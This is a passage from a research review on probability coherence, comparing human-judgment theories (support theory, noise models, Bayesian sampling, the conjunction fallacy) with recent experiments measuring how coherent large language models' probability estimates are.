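These random mistakes do not cancel out, except when an event has a probability of 50%. A rare event has more "no" marks that can turn into "yes" than "yes" marks that can turn into "no", so its estimate is too high on average. A common event's estimate is too low on average for the opposite reason. The repaired bridge report, whose confidences are coherent, illustrates this effect with d at 10%.

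| Principal cause | Coherent probability | Average estimate with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A bad weld | 35% | 38% |
| Poor steel | 30% | 34% |
| Another material defect | 0% | 10% |
| Any material defect | 65% | 62% |
| No material defect | 35% | 38% |

The three kinds of material defect now add up to 82%, 20 points more than the 62% for a material defect of any kind. In general, splitting an event into n parts adds (n − 1)d to the total, because d is added once for each part but only once for the whole. But "any material defect" and "no material defect" still add up to 100%, since noise lowers one by as much as it raises the other. Costello and Watts thus get both of support theory's main findings, the excess over several possibilities and the correct total over two, without assuming that people neglect any possibilities.

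Their main evidence is a sum in which the noise should vanish. For any two claims A and B, the probability laws require

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Noise adds d to each of the four estimates, but two are added and two subtracted, so the d's cancel and the average should still be zero. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's averages were very close to zero, although their separate estimates were biased. That is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb that ignore probability theory, because the biases would have to cancel by chance.

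But noise can't explain all of the excess. In this model, the probabilities of four rival possibilities add up to 1 + 2d on average. Since d can't sensibly exceed one half, at which point every estimate is 50%, the total can't average more than 200%. A fixed rate of misreading should also produce the same total every time, but Koehler and colleagues' totals for four possible majors ranged from 142% to 218% depending on the course. A rate that varied with the course could explain why the totals differed, but not why one reached 218%.

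### Small samples and limited searches

The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020, leads to nearly the same numbers for a different reason. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, set out its formulas. A person asked about the weld imagines a few collapses, counts those in which the weld was to blame, and then moves the result towards 50%, because a small sample is weak evidence. If the person draws N samples and starts from a symmetric prior of strength β, the average answer for an event with probability p is

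(Np + β) / (N + 2β).

With eight samples and β equal to 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as the noise formula with d at 10%. The adjustment adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the eight samples. Someone who finds no bad weld among eight imagined collapses therefore answers 10% instead of 0%, which is sensible because eight samples can't rule anything out. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but making the same adjustment to every answer makes them incoherent together.

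The sampler's answers should become more coherent with more thought, since 98 samples would cut the adjustment from ten points to at most one. Its repeated answers should also vary most for events near 50%, because samples of those events vary most. Costello and Watts' imaginary person reads every episode in memory, and that person's repeated answers vary equally for likely and unlikely events.

Other accounts are based on memory retrieval. Minerva-DM, a model by Dougherty and colleagues, estimates an event's probability by counting the remembered items that are similar enough to it. Some of those items resemble the event but aren't instances of it, so the estimate is too high. Splitting an event into more parts adds more of these false matches. Costello and Watts object that a process that can only raise estimates can't explain why the estimates for two complementary events add up to 100%,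 because if one is too high, the other must be too low.

In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman observe that people can reason almost perfectly when a task supplies the possible explanations, but go wrong when they have to think of explanations themselves. In their model, a person moves from one hypothesis to another, tending to stay with the more probable ones, and judges an event by how often the search visits it. An unlimited search would give the right answer, but people stop early, so their judgment depends on where they start. If a question mentions a bad weld, the search starts among likely material defects and may find several more. If it mentions faulty paint, the search starts at an unlikely defect and soon moves on, perhaps to a cause that isn't a material defect, such as a ship collision. The model therefore predicts an excess with typical examples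 and a shortfall with atypical ones, and Dasgupta and colleagues produced both in the same experimental set-up. They confirmed only part of what the model predicts about time pressure and mental load.

### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known violation of the laws of probability is judging two claims joined by "and" to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power. In some of their tests, more than 80% of people judged Linda more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. The same mistake is easy to make with a long accident report. "A bad weld failed after inspectors, under pressure to reopen the road, signed it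 off" can sound more convincing than "a bad weld failed", although it claims more.

Some people may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", which would make their answers sensible. When experimenters ruled this out by adding that option, or avoided the word "probability" by asking people to bet, the error rate fell to between 10% and 50%. When they asked how many of a group of women like Linda fit each description, it was between 20% and 40%. People do commit the fallacy, but less often than the Linda problem suggests.

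Tversky and Kahneman explained the conjunction fallacy by representativeness: Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. But the fallacy also occurs when resemblance can't be the reason. Costello and Watts cite experiments in which people committed it when they bet on future events, judged imaginary aliens they knew nothing about, or judged a joint claim about two unrelated people.

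Support theory permits the fallacy but doesn't predict when it will occur. Its inequalities require the packed description "a bad weld" to have no more support than a list of the ways a weld can fail, but they allow it to have less support than one vivid item on that list.

In the noise model, the average estimates are in the right order, but individual estimates vary, so a joint claim sometimes gets a higher estimate than one of its parts. This happens most often when the joint claim is nearly as likely as its less likely part. Suppose a person remembers 100 episodes and misreads whether a claim was true in a quarter of them. If the claim has a probability of 20% and the joint claim has 18%, the joint claim will get the higher estimate about 40% of the time. If the joint claim has only 5%, that falls to about 10%. The rate can't exceed 50%, because that is what chance would produce if the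 two claims were equally likely. Costello and Watts point out that the rates in the controlled experiments mostly stay below this limit. The limit no longer holds if people misread complicated events more often than simple ones.

In the Bayesian sampler, a joint claim can get a higher answer than one of its parts even on average, if people draw fewer samples for joint events. With β at 1 and eight samples, a claim with a probability of 20% gets an average answer of 26%. A joint claim with a probability of 15%, judged from only two samples, gets 32.5%. In Minerva-DM, there is a third reason for the reversal. Memory may count cases that match only one half of the joint claim because they are similar enough to it.

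Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues proposed that people average the parts, giving more weight to the less likely one. If someone gives the weld 35% and careless inspection 80%, and the weld has three quarters of the weight, the joint claim gets about 46%. An average always lies above the smaller number, so people should commit the fallacy almost every time, avoiding it only when random error pushes the joint estimate low enough. People whose estimates vary less should therefore commit it more often, whereas under the noise model they should commit it less often. A language model is a good test subject because its users can change how much its answers vary.

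Some researchers use the mathematics of quantum theory and assume that people judge the two parts of a joint claim in sequence, starting with the more likely one. The joint claim can then seem more probable than one of its parts, but never more probable than both. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, argue that GPT-5 fits this pattern because it almost never rated a joint claim above both parts, while people often did. They concede that GPT-5 made too few errors of any kind for a clear test. A small amount of noise would also produce this pattern when one part is much more likely than the other, because the joint estimate would rarely exceed the estimate for the more likely part.

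### Tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths applied these ideas to language models early on. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, all long superseded, on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as rain and cold, and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked the models for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that would equal zero if the probabilities were coherent, including the one in which noise cancels out.

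The models deviated in the same way as people. Sums with equally many added and subtracted terms came out near zero, those with one extra added term were too high, and those with two extra were about twice as far off. Both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict this, since every unmatched term contributes one more d. The larger models deviated less. When the researchers repeated their questions, the answers varied most near 50%, as the sampler predicts, although a noise model that used only a sample of memory would predict this too.

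Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler account because they think learning to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text. They acknowledge that their results don't separate the two accounts, and that someone who answered 50% to everything would produce the same pattern in the sums. So the pattern shows that the models' answers were too high by a roughly constant amount, which many mechanisms could cause.

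Direct tests of packed against unpacked descriptions in language models are very rare. Li and colleagues ran one in September 2026 on Qwen3.8-27B and on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 problems had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In separate requests, they asked whether the label was "not X" and whether it was "either Y or Z", which is the same event with its parts listed. Support theory predicts that the list will get at least as much probability as "not X". Both models gave it less, by 5.0 points for Jev and 6.3 for Qwen.

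This counts against the idea that merely mentioning the parts raises a model's confidence. It hardly tests the idea that a list brings back forgotten possibilities, because every question began by defining all three labels. The comparison also depends on how each model handles the words "not" and "or", and the researchers used only one wording of each. Nobody appears to have given a current model the equivalent of the homicide problem or the shortened fault tree. The opposite words that Petridis and colleagues tested, such as "likely" and "unlikely", are not a substitute, as they note, because the words do not divide an event into parts.

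Li and colleagues' averages allow a rough test of the noise formula. Jev gave single labels 38.0% on average, when coherence requires 33.3%, so the three labels added up to 114%. That corresponds to a d of 14%, for which the formula predicts an average of 62.0% for events that cover two labels. Jev's average for "either Y or Z" was 62.4%, close to the prediction, but its average for "not X" was 67.4%. The two phrases describe the same event, and random misreading should not depend on the wording. Qwen's probabilities for the three labels, taken from the first word of its reply, added up to only 71%. Neither noise, the sampler, nor the discounting of rivals in support theory can bring a three-way total below 100%, so none of them explains both models.

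### Predictions for a long answer

Some features of the human experiments may not carry over to models. A model may overlook possibilities as people do, but it can process everything in its prompt at once, so forgetting may matter only for causes that nobody has mentioned. Psychologists usually give different versions of a question to different people, and a tester can imitate this by asking each version in a fresh session. But even a thousand sessions with one model test only one subject, so they can't show that models in general share a bias.

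At a temperature of zero, a model also gives nearly the same answer each time, so if it rates a joint claim as more likely than one of its parts, it will do so on every repetition. Random variation between answers can't explain such an error, though a constant pull towards 50% still could. The closest thing to time pressure may be a limit on how much a model reasons before it answers, but it is unknown whether such a limit acts like a smaller number of samples. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had their students rate the examples for typicality, and a tester would have to find out separately which material defects a model treats as typical.

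Famous problems are unreliable tests because models have probably read about them. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* that Jev answered a classic conjunction problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Noise that affected both claims equally could not have made Jev wrong more than half the time.

The predictions in the table below either follow from the formulas or extend an account to a case its inventors did not discuss. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler share a column because they predict the same averages. The experiments assume that each question goes to a fresh session, because a model that sees its other answers can adjust to them.

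| Feature of the answer | Support theory | Noise model and Bayesian sampler | Memory search | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long list of rival causes | The total exceeds 100% and grows with the list, but a cause with no support adds nothing. | The total exceeds 100% and grows by the same amount for every added cause, even an absurd one. | The total is near 100% if the question names every cause. Otherwise typical causes raise it and atypical ones lower it. | Add several absurd causes to the list and see whether the total rises. |
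| A neglected "other cause" | Its confidence is below its true share and rises when the question names its contents. | Its confidence is too high if its true share is under 50%. | Its confidence is too low until the question names its contents. | Supply notes on 100 past collapses, 30 of them from causes missing from the list, and see whether "other" gets more or less than 30%. |
| More evidence that fits every cause | The total rises, because strong support for one cause leads to neglect of the rest. | The total stays the same, or falls if the evidence prompts more samples. | The total stays the same if the evidence favours no cause over another. | Add clues that fit all the causes equally well and compare the totals before and after. |
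| A vivid joint scenario | It may get more confidence than one of its parts, and may do so consistently. | It beats its part in at most half of the answers, unless joint claims suffer more noise or get fewer samples. | It beats its part when many remembered cases match half of the story. | Write new scenarios that are equally likely but differ in vividness, and repeat each question at several temperatures. |
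| An atypical example of a category | The category's confidence stays the same or rises. | It stays the same, unless the longer wording brings more noise. | It falls. | Compare "a material defect" with "a bad weld or another material defect" and "faulty paint or another material defect". |

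## How coherent models are when asked about each claim separately

A model that answers each question in a fresh session can't adjust its confidences to fit one another. If they still fit together, the model must have judged the evidence in much the same way each time. In several experiments from 2026 that tested models this way, the most coherent models came within about two percentage points of agreement when each question contained all the evidence. Models did much worse when they had to link several uncertain claims, recall facts or estimate quantities they did not know, although some of the reported violations of the laws of probability may not be violations.

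### Direct and rebuilt probabilities

The law of total probability requires a model's direct estimate of a probability to match the value implied by its other answers. In the repaired bridge report, for example, the model's other answers fixed the probability of a mid-span start at 59%. In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested whether models obey this law when they have to infer the hidden cause from records. This matters for Scientist AI, a system proposed by the organization LawZero, because it could answer either directly or by averaging over possible explanations.

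One test item describes a textile plant that may close and gives the track records of several news sources that have reported on it. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Given these records, the probability that one source, a gazette, is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. The model received the same records five times and gave one number each time: the overall chance of closing, the probability of each kind of gazette, and the chance of closing given each kind.

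| Kind of item | What the model sees | Hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Reports on a claim and the track record of each source | Whether one source is careful or careless |
| Diagnosis | An inspection log for a machine with one of three faults | Which fault is present |
| Cause and effect | A table of counts, such as how batteries from two production lines fared after slow and fast charging | A factor that distorts the comparison, such as the production line |
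| Linked claims | A claim split into parts, with reports on the parts from sources of varying reliability | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

The linked claims came from HoVer, a collection of claims that take several facts to check, with invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory. Every kind of item except cause-and-effect came in two versions, one that stated all the probabilities and one that used only words such as "usually".

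Potash measured the gap between the direct and the rebuilt probability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If the bridge report put the probability of a mid-span start at 70% instead of 59%, the gap would be 0.48.

Each model answered the same 1,590 requests. The average gaps in the table cover 90 items. The next two columns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, come from a subset that Potash asked in three wordings.

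| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
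| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. That difference could easily be due to chance, but both models were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

The kind of item mattered at least as much as the model. On source and diagnosis items that stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055, because the models only had to do a calculation and did it correctly. The largest gaps were on linked claims described in words, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. Vague words were not the main difficulty, since they averaged only 0.08 and 0.11 on diagnosis items that were also described in words.

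The cause-and-effect items produced almost no gaps, with two exceptions. One item asked what share of all the batteries would keep their capacity if the laboratory charged them all slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is the share among the batteries that the laboratory had actually charged slowly, most of them from the better-performing line. Its answers to the separate questions about each line were all correct, and combining them gives the right answer, 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging, although its separate answers were also correct.

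### Noise and persistent incoherence

A gap can arise because a model's answers vary from one request to the next, or because its judgments conflict. Suppose a model's gaps on one item are +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 across three wordings. They average zero, so the model is unstable but shows no consistent conflict. If the gaps are instead +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, their average absolute size is smaller (0.3 rather than 0.4), but they all have the same sign, so asking again will not remove them.

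Potash separated the two by treating each gap as a fixed part that belongs to the item plus a random part that changes with the wording. The variance of the random part, σ², comes from how much the three gaps for an item differ. Even for a perfectly coherent model, the average of three noisy gaps is rarely exactly zero, and its expected square is σ²/3. The estimate of persistent incoherence is therefore

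√(average over items of (mean gap)² − σ²/3),

or zero if the quantity under the root is negative.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent incoherence is 0.28 and GLM's is only 0.11. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

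In most of the models, very little of the persistent part was a bias shared by all items. A model's direct answer was too high to be consistent with its other answers on some items and too low on others, so subtracting a fixed amount from every direct answer would not help.

The estimates rest on 83 comparisons, so their intervals are wide, and Opus's zero is not evidence that it is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The three wordings also differed only in their opening phrase ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). Every conditional question asked the model to suppose that it had learned something "from a completely reliable check". If a model misunderstood that phrase, the resulting gap would appear in all three wordings and be counted as persistent incoherence.

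### Large gaps and wrong answers

Potash's items have known right answers, and in every model the incoherent answers were also less accurate. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The average error of direct answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1.

Some of this link is arithmetic, because if the direct and the rebuilt probability differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.25 or more. If the errors in the two were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the gap would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the size of the direct answer's error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, as they might when a model misreads the records in the same way each time, the rank correlation would fall to about 0.17, because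 shared errors cancel out of the gap.

Haiku's correlation of 0.40 is therefore close to what arithmetic alone could produce, while GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.62 is well above it. The extra correlation most likely arises because harder items lead to both errors and conflicting answers.

When the gap between a model's direct and rebuilt answers is large, either answer may be the less accurate one. For gaps above 0.5, Gemini's direct answers had an average error of 1.68 and its rebuilt ones 1.25, but Haiku's rebuilt answers were worse than its direct ones, at 1.41 against 0.89. Answers with gaps below 0.1 still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41. Part of that error comes from the wording of the questions, since the right answer to a question described in words depends on the exact number Potash had assigned to a word like "usually".

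Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differ from the others in many other ways. A better comparison is between the three wordings of the same item, since a model sometimes reasoned for longer on one wording than on another. Within an item, the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the gap ranged from −0.08 to +0.13 across models, and it was not clearly different from zero for any of them.

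### Confidence near certainty

The method of measuring confidence can also hide violations. Matta and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model: the number the model stated, the probability it gave to "true" when judging its own answer, and the agreement among 16 sampled answers (SliCK).

Stated numbers and probabilities of "true" both clustered near the ends of the scale. Across its 16 attempts at a question, the model often gave several different answers, each with a confidence near 100%. Only one answer could be right, so the confidences should have added up to 100%. The totals differed from 100% by an average of about 506 percentage points for stated numbers and 413 for probabilities of "true".

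The same near-certainty makes other tests easy to pass. A model that gives every claim 99% gives a bad weld and a material defect the same score, which satisfies the entailment rule. It would also nearly satisfy the rule for multiplying the probabilities of two steps, since 99% of 99% is about 98%. With near-certain scores, Matta and colleagues found entailment violations on only 4.9% of questions.

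Agreement among answers gave a wider range of confidences. These confidences add up to 100% automatically, so this method can't fail that test. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.78 for stated numbers. It gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time, compared with 56% for stated numbers. But it raised the rate of entailment violations to 31%.

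### What the 31% counts

The 31% comes from MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two steps. One about the bridge would be "In which town did the firm that built the bridge have its office?", which requires identifying the builder and then finding its town. Matta and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its top answer to the whole question. They then named the correct builder, asked only for that firm's town, and measured the confidence in the top answer again. They counted a violation if the second confidence was lower than the first, because a person who can answer the whole question can also answer its second step.

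That argument fails when the model is wrong about the builder. Suppose the model is 90% confident that a firm called Hale built the bridge and 10% confident that a firm called Moss did. It is 95% confident that Hale's office was in Leeds. For Moss's office, it assigns 0% to Leeds and its highest probability, 40%, to York. Who built the bridge doesn't affect where either firm had its office.

| Builder and town | Probability |
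|---|---|
| Hale, in Leeds | 85.5% |
| Hale, in another town | 4.5% |
| Moss, in York | 4% |
| Moss, in another town | 6% |

These numbers form a probability distribution, so the model is coherent. Its top answer to the whole question is Leeds, at 85.5%. The correct builder was Moss. When the researchers tell the model this and ask for Moss's town, its top answer is York, at 40%. The measure counts the 45.5-point difference as a violation, although the model has only responded sensibly to surprising information.

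The mistake is treating an easier question as an entailed claim. "The builder's office was in Leeds" doesn't entail "Moss's office was in York". A valid test would compare "Moss built the bridge and had its office in York" with "Moss had its office in York". The model gives these 4% and 40%, in the order the law requires. The researchers' conjunction test has the same problem. It would multiply the 10% for Moss by the 40% for York and compare the result, 4%, with the 85.5% for Leeds.

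Chance can also produce apparent violations. If the model's true confidence is 70% on both questions and it answers each 16 times, the whole question will get the higher share about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues' 31% includes differences of this kind. In another of their tests, rewording a question changed the agreement among answers by 16 points on average.

The researchers' temperature of 0.5 may distort the comparison further. Suppose the favourite answer to the whole question has a probability of 50% and five rivals have 10% each, while the second step has only two candidates, at 55% and 45%. The top confidence rises from 50% to 55%, as the researchers' rule requires. But if the temperature squares each answer's probability and rescales the total to 100%, the favourites will appear in about 83% and 60% of the samples. The measured confidence will then fall between the two, and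 the measure will record a violation.

We can't tell from the 31% how many of the violations are real. Sorting the questions by whether the model already identified the right first step would remove most of the false alarms of the Moss kind, and repeating the test with fresh samples would measure the effect of chance. Matta and colleagues report rates from 14% to 40%, mostly with standard errors of seven to nine points, for five other models, all older than those in Potash's study. They also found that asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step cut its average deviation on conjunctions from 0.24 to 0.14. The model may have become more coherent, but the deviation would also shrink if the model merely identified the right builder more often.

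### Wholes and their parts

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) applied the law of total probability to estimates about groups of people. The researchers split a population in two, split each part again, and so on, and asked models about the subgroups at every level. Suppose 55% of a town's residents are under 50, and a model estimates that 70% of the under-50s and 40% of the other residents want the bridge rebuilt. It should then estimate 0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 40%, or 56.5%, for the whole town.

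Leading models widely violated this rule across several subjects. Wolf and colleagues focused on persona prompting, in which a model answers as a certain kind of person would. Combining a model's estimates for small subgroups often produced totals that matched data from real people better than its direct estimate for the whole population. The researchers call this the macro fallacy and conclude that models contain information about subgroups that they don't reliably use when estimating for the whole population.

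Rebuilding an answer from its parts does not always make it more accurate. In Potash's experiment, the rebuilt probability was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model. The models had all the relevant records each time, so asking about the parts could not improve their answers by helping them recall facts.

*Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) tests the same rule as for a partition, but with head counts instead of probabilities. The US census divides each county into tracts and each tract into block groups, so the populations of a tract's block groups must add up to the tract's population. In their larger study, the researchers asked three OpenAI models to estimate the populations of 300 tracts around Chicago and, in separate sessions, of the 964 block groups inside them. They averaged three answers to each question.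 The table gives the median difference between the sum of a model's block-group estimates and its estimate for the tract.

| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

The median absolute difference across all tracts was 16% to 27%. Random variation between answers alone would very rarely have produced a median above 6% to 11%. In the top row, the tract and its only block group are the same piece of land, yet the models estimated a smaller population when the question called it a block group.

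Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to estimates being pulled towards the typical size. An estimator who knows little about an area does well to guess near the average for areas of that kind. If every block group gets a similar estimate, the sum grows with the number of block groups, while the estimate for the tract stays near the size of a typical tract. Simple statistical formulas that estimated one area at a time produced the same pattern.

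Shah and colleagues count every discrepancy as the model's error, but their questions did not all contain the same information. A model asked about "Block Group 5" can infer that the tract has at least five block groups and is therefore probably large. It can't infer this from the question about the whole tract. Someone with coherent opinions could give a higher total after learning this, just as the model in the Moss example could become less confident. In a smaller study of 30 tracts, the researchers told the models how many block groups each tract had. The median discrepancy fell from 12.0% to 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna, but it rose from 15.3% to 19.8% for GPT-5.4. Missing information therefore explains at most part of the discrepancy.

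The smaller study also varied how much GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned. From low to high effort, the typical disagreement between two estimates for the same tract fell from 12.0% to 8.5%, but the discrepancy between tracts and block groups went from 12.0% to 13.4%. More reasoning made the answers more repeatable but not more coherent. If extra reasoning works like extra samples, this counts against the Bayesian sampler as an account of these models, because the sampler's answers should become more coherent with more samples.

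Labels also form hierarchies, in which the probability of a category should equal the total for its labels. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested this on 2,500 short texts from three datasets, using Jev and Laya, a small open model that also returns probabilities instead of text. Each model chose among broad categories, such as "banking", and, in a separate request, among all the specific labels, such as "pay bill". Making the two sets of answers agree would require moving 22% to 35% of Jev's probability between categories, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% of Laya's.

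Joy also listed the same options in a different order, which gives a rough measure of the noise. Reordering moved 6% to 17% of Jev's probability among the specific labels. That is less than the disagreement on each dataset, so order alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. For Laya, reordering moved 45% to 55%, so much of its disagreement may be instability. Laya's software also sharpens its probabilities more when the list of options is long, which can make its answers about categories and labels disagree even if the underlying scores are compatible.

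Other disagreements come from ambiguous labels. In one text, someone asked for help paying an electricity bill. Jev gave 100% to "pay bill" but 0% to "banking", the category that contains it, and favoured a category called "utility". A person could easily make the same choice, because the dataset uses "utility" in an unusual sense. Such ambiguity can be mistaken for incoherence, as can extraction errors in checks of long reports.

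### Whether models err in the same direction as people

Support theory and the noise model both predict that separate judgments of three or more rival possibilities will add up to more than 100%. With d at 10%, the noise formula predicts a total of 110% for three possibilities. In Potash's experiment, the totals generally did not exceed 100%. Across a set of checks that included the three possible faults of a machine, the median departure from 100% was at most two points for every model. The memory-search account fits this result better, because the question named every fault and the models had no others to retrieve.

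An excess did appear when models had to forecast events. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) gave each outcome of a partition to a different AI agent. In the worst case, four agents forecast which sector would produce the largest American AI startup IPO of 2026, with "other" as one of the four sectors. Their probabilities added up to 250%, above the noise model's limit of 200% for four possibilities. Neglecting the rival sectors could explain this total, but an agent may also have overrated a sector because it was assigned to it. In three other partitions, each with three outcomes, the total came within about one point of 100%. Kotawala attributes totals this close to 100% to partitions with only two real candidates, or to training data that pointed strongly to two of the outcomes. But in two of these three partitions, even the least likely outcome got 18%.

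The models erred in different directions on the linked claims, which are conjunctions. Haiku and DeepSeek leaned towards the conjunction fallacy, but Gemini leaned the other way, by 0.32 log-odds on the items described in words. An account of human judgment that predicts the same direction for everybody can't explain the errors of all three models.

Potash's main test would barely detect one human tendency, however, which is to pull every answer towards 50%. If a model did this as the noise formula describes, with d at 10%, it would give the textile plant a 34.6% chance of closing, almost four points too high. It would also give a 30.6% chance that the gazette is careful, and a chance of closing of 19.1% if the gazette is careful and 39.9% if it is careless. Combining these three figures gives 33.5%, only about one point, or 0.045 log-odds, from the direct answer, and the direction of the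 gap varies from item to item. The totals for the three faults are a better test of such a pull, and they show little sign of it.

Models do best when a question includes the evidence, names all the possibilities and leaves only a calculation to do. A bridge report is more like Potash's linked claims described in words, because its conclusions depend on several uncertain findings and its sources seldom give exact probabilities. On those linked claims, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku. For a claim near 50%, these gaps correspond to errors of about 4 and 19 percentage points.

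## What changes when the claims stand in the same response

When a model writes one long report, each new confidence is generated from text that includes the earlier ones. This can make later confidences more consistent with earlier ones, but an early guess can also bias later ones away from the evidence. Several experiments have compared answering questions together in one response with answering each in its own session. The answers were often more consistent with each other when they shared a response, but these experiments used short lists of questions rather than reports.

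### One day on the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar began with separate sessions. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, without the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a gain of less than one standard deviation, and a larger gain. Taking one, two or three ranges at a time gives 14 events, such as "any gain". They asked about each event in a fresh session, and the model answered to four decimal places.

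The researchers then ran their linear program on the 14 answers for each stock-day. Of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average arbitrage profit, 0.0021 per unit staked. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199. On a typical stock-day, at least one of Mistral's answers would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

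Profits differed almost a hundredfold across models, but average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while accuracy clearly separated only 32. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Part of this contrast comes from the task and the measures. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that distribution would have a Brier score of about 0.205, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the models' scores had little room to differ. The Brier score also squares errors, which makes incoherence look small. A profit of 0.2 guarantees that some coherent list would lower the total Brier penalty by at least 0.04, but that averages only about 0.003 for each of the 14 events. Incoherence that would badly distort a budget can therefore have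 little effect on an accuracy score.

Profits rose when the questions had richer logical ties. With GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers added 16 questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would make a large gain. This raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the original profit. Extra claims can never lower a bettor's profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size, each with four single events and four joint ones. In the "linked" sets, some of the joint events together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, no single event had all its parts on the list. The profit was higher on the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Since every question had its own session, the choice of set could not have changed the answers, and the linked sets only added an equation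 that the answers had to satisfy. An accident report has many ties of this kind, so we can infer little about it from the low profit on 14 questions about one stock.

The wording around a question mattered even more. In other tests on GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers inserted a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven notes raised the profit, including one about having had coffee and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases, about tenfold, came from the notes in which the requester expressed optimism or a gut feeling of "around 70%".

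A slight pull towards 70% is enough for an effect of that size. If the note moves every answer a twentieth of the way there, the confidences in the four ranges add up to 109% instead of 100%, and a bettor can make at least 0.022. The same hint of 70% comes with both the question about a gain and the question about a loss, although it can't be right for both. In a long report, every claim is surrounded by unrelated sentences, some of which contain numbers.

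Adding relevant information to the prompt had mixed effects. The profit fell when the prompt included the number of past returns in each range, probably because those counts already add up and the model could copy them. It rose when the model was told to count the returns itself and then apply its own judgment, and when the prompt included the company's name or a headline about it. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds.

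### Asking several questions at once

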